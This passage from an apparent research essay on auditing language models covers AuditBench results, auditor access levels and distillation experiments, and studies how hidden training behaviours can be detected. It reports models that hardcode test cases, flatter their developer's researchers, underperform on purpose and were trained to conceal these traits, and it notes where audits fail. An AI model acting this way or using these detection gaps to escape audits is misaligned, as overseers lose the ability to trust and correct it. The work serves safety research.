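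An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read internal activity helped less, and only with some models. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and then been trained with SFT not to confess, and in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned it from demonstrations and then been trained with KTO not to confess.

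Useful evidence did not always lead the agent to the right conclusion. In the model that hardcoded test cases, one tool found features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another model, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, user persona sampling produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This helped the agent find the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs when the model had learned from demonstrations.

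The imitated users are evidence about the training data but only weak evidence of whether error or reward shaped the model. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained on demonstrations, they calculated the loss only on the assistant's replies, so the users' messages were context that the model was not trained to predict. Prompts are also context in RL, so a model trained by reward might reveal its training prompts in a similar way.

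AuditBench also doesn't score guesses about the training signal. An auditor who inferred training by reward whenever a model hardcoded test cases would be wrong about every model in the benchmark with that behaviour. Researchers could extend the benchmark by teaching each behaviour once with demonstrations and once with a reward, then asking auditors to identify both the behaviour and the signal. The two versions would need matching learning rates and equally strong behaviour, or auditors could identify the signal from those differences instead.

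### What each level of access allows

Each row of the table adds to the access in the rows above it.

| Access | What an auditor can do | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Test behaviour and measure how much answers vary | A student can give the same answers as its reward-trained teacher |
| Weights | Read and change internal activity | It is unclear what training changed |
| Reference model | Measure changes in weights, features and probabilities | The learning rate or the data may explain the changes |
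| Checkpoints | Find the stage in which a behaviour appeared | A later stage may only bring out what an earlier one taught |
| Training data and records | Establish what feedback the model received | The data may come from a model that learned from reward |
| Ability to retrain | Remove or replace a signal and observe the effect | The behaviour may have formed in a teacher |

Output access can be enough to find a behaviour, since AuditBench's most successful tools needed nothing more. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite an audit in which a team with output access failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed, and Kocher and colleagues report that the team classified only one of five models correctly. An interface that returns full logits is more useful than one that returns only text, because an auditor who can also get the reference model's full logits could use Diff Mining without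 seeing any weights.

Outside evaluators of the newest models often have only the kinds of access near the top of the table. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lists access through an interface to the final model, to a "railfree" version and to the model's raw reasoning, along with OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. It lists no reference model or earlier checkpoints. This access may be enough for measuring capabilities, which was METR's main aim, but METR warns that outsiders would need much deeper access to a developer's systems to check whether training is teaching models to evade monitoring.

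When a model has been through several training stages, the choice of reference model determines which stages' effects a comparison measures. Comparing R1 with V3-Base would combine the effects of all four stages, while comparing it with Dev3 would isolate the last one. Checkpoints between stages would let an auditor test when a behaviour first appeared. In Khalifa's experiment, the informative checkpoint would be the one before SFT, because hacking was already latent when RL began.

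Training data are the best evidence of what feedback a model received, but reading them may not explain the model's behaviour. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models were trained on examples from teachers with an unsafe bias, after a filter had removed the examples that showed it. The students still acquired the bias, although the remaining examples contained less consequential actions than those of an unbiased model. The visible differences were mostly in style, such as plans of about 9 to 14 words instead of 65. Comparing models' internal activity may help in such cases. One of Minder and colleagues' models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and their agent discovered this without asking the model any questions.

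Retraining gives the most direct evidence, provided that the auditor retrains the right model. If a new student trained on solutions written by people instead of by R1 does not write "wait" and correct itself, this would show that the habit came from R1's text, but not that R1 needed a reward to develop it. To test whether R1 needed one, the auditor would have to retrain R1 without any reward, and without text from R1-Zero, then distil it into another student. R1's base model has 671 billion parameters, so few people outside its developer could afford the experiment.
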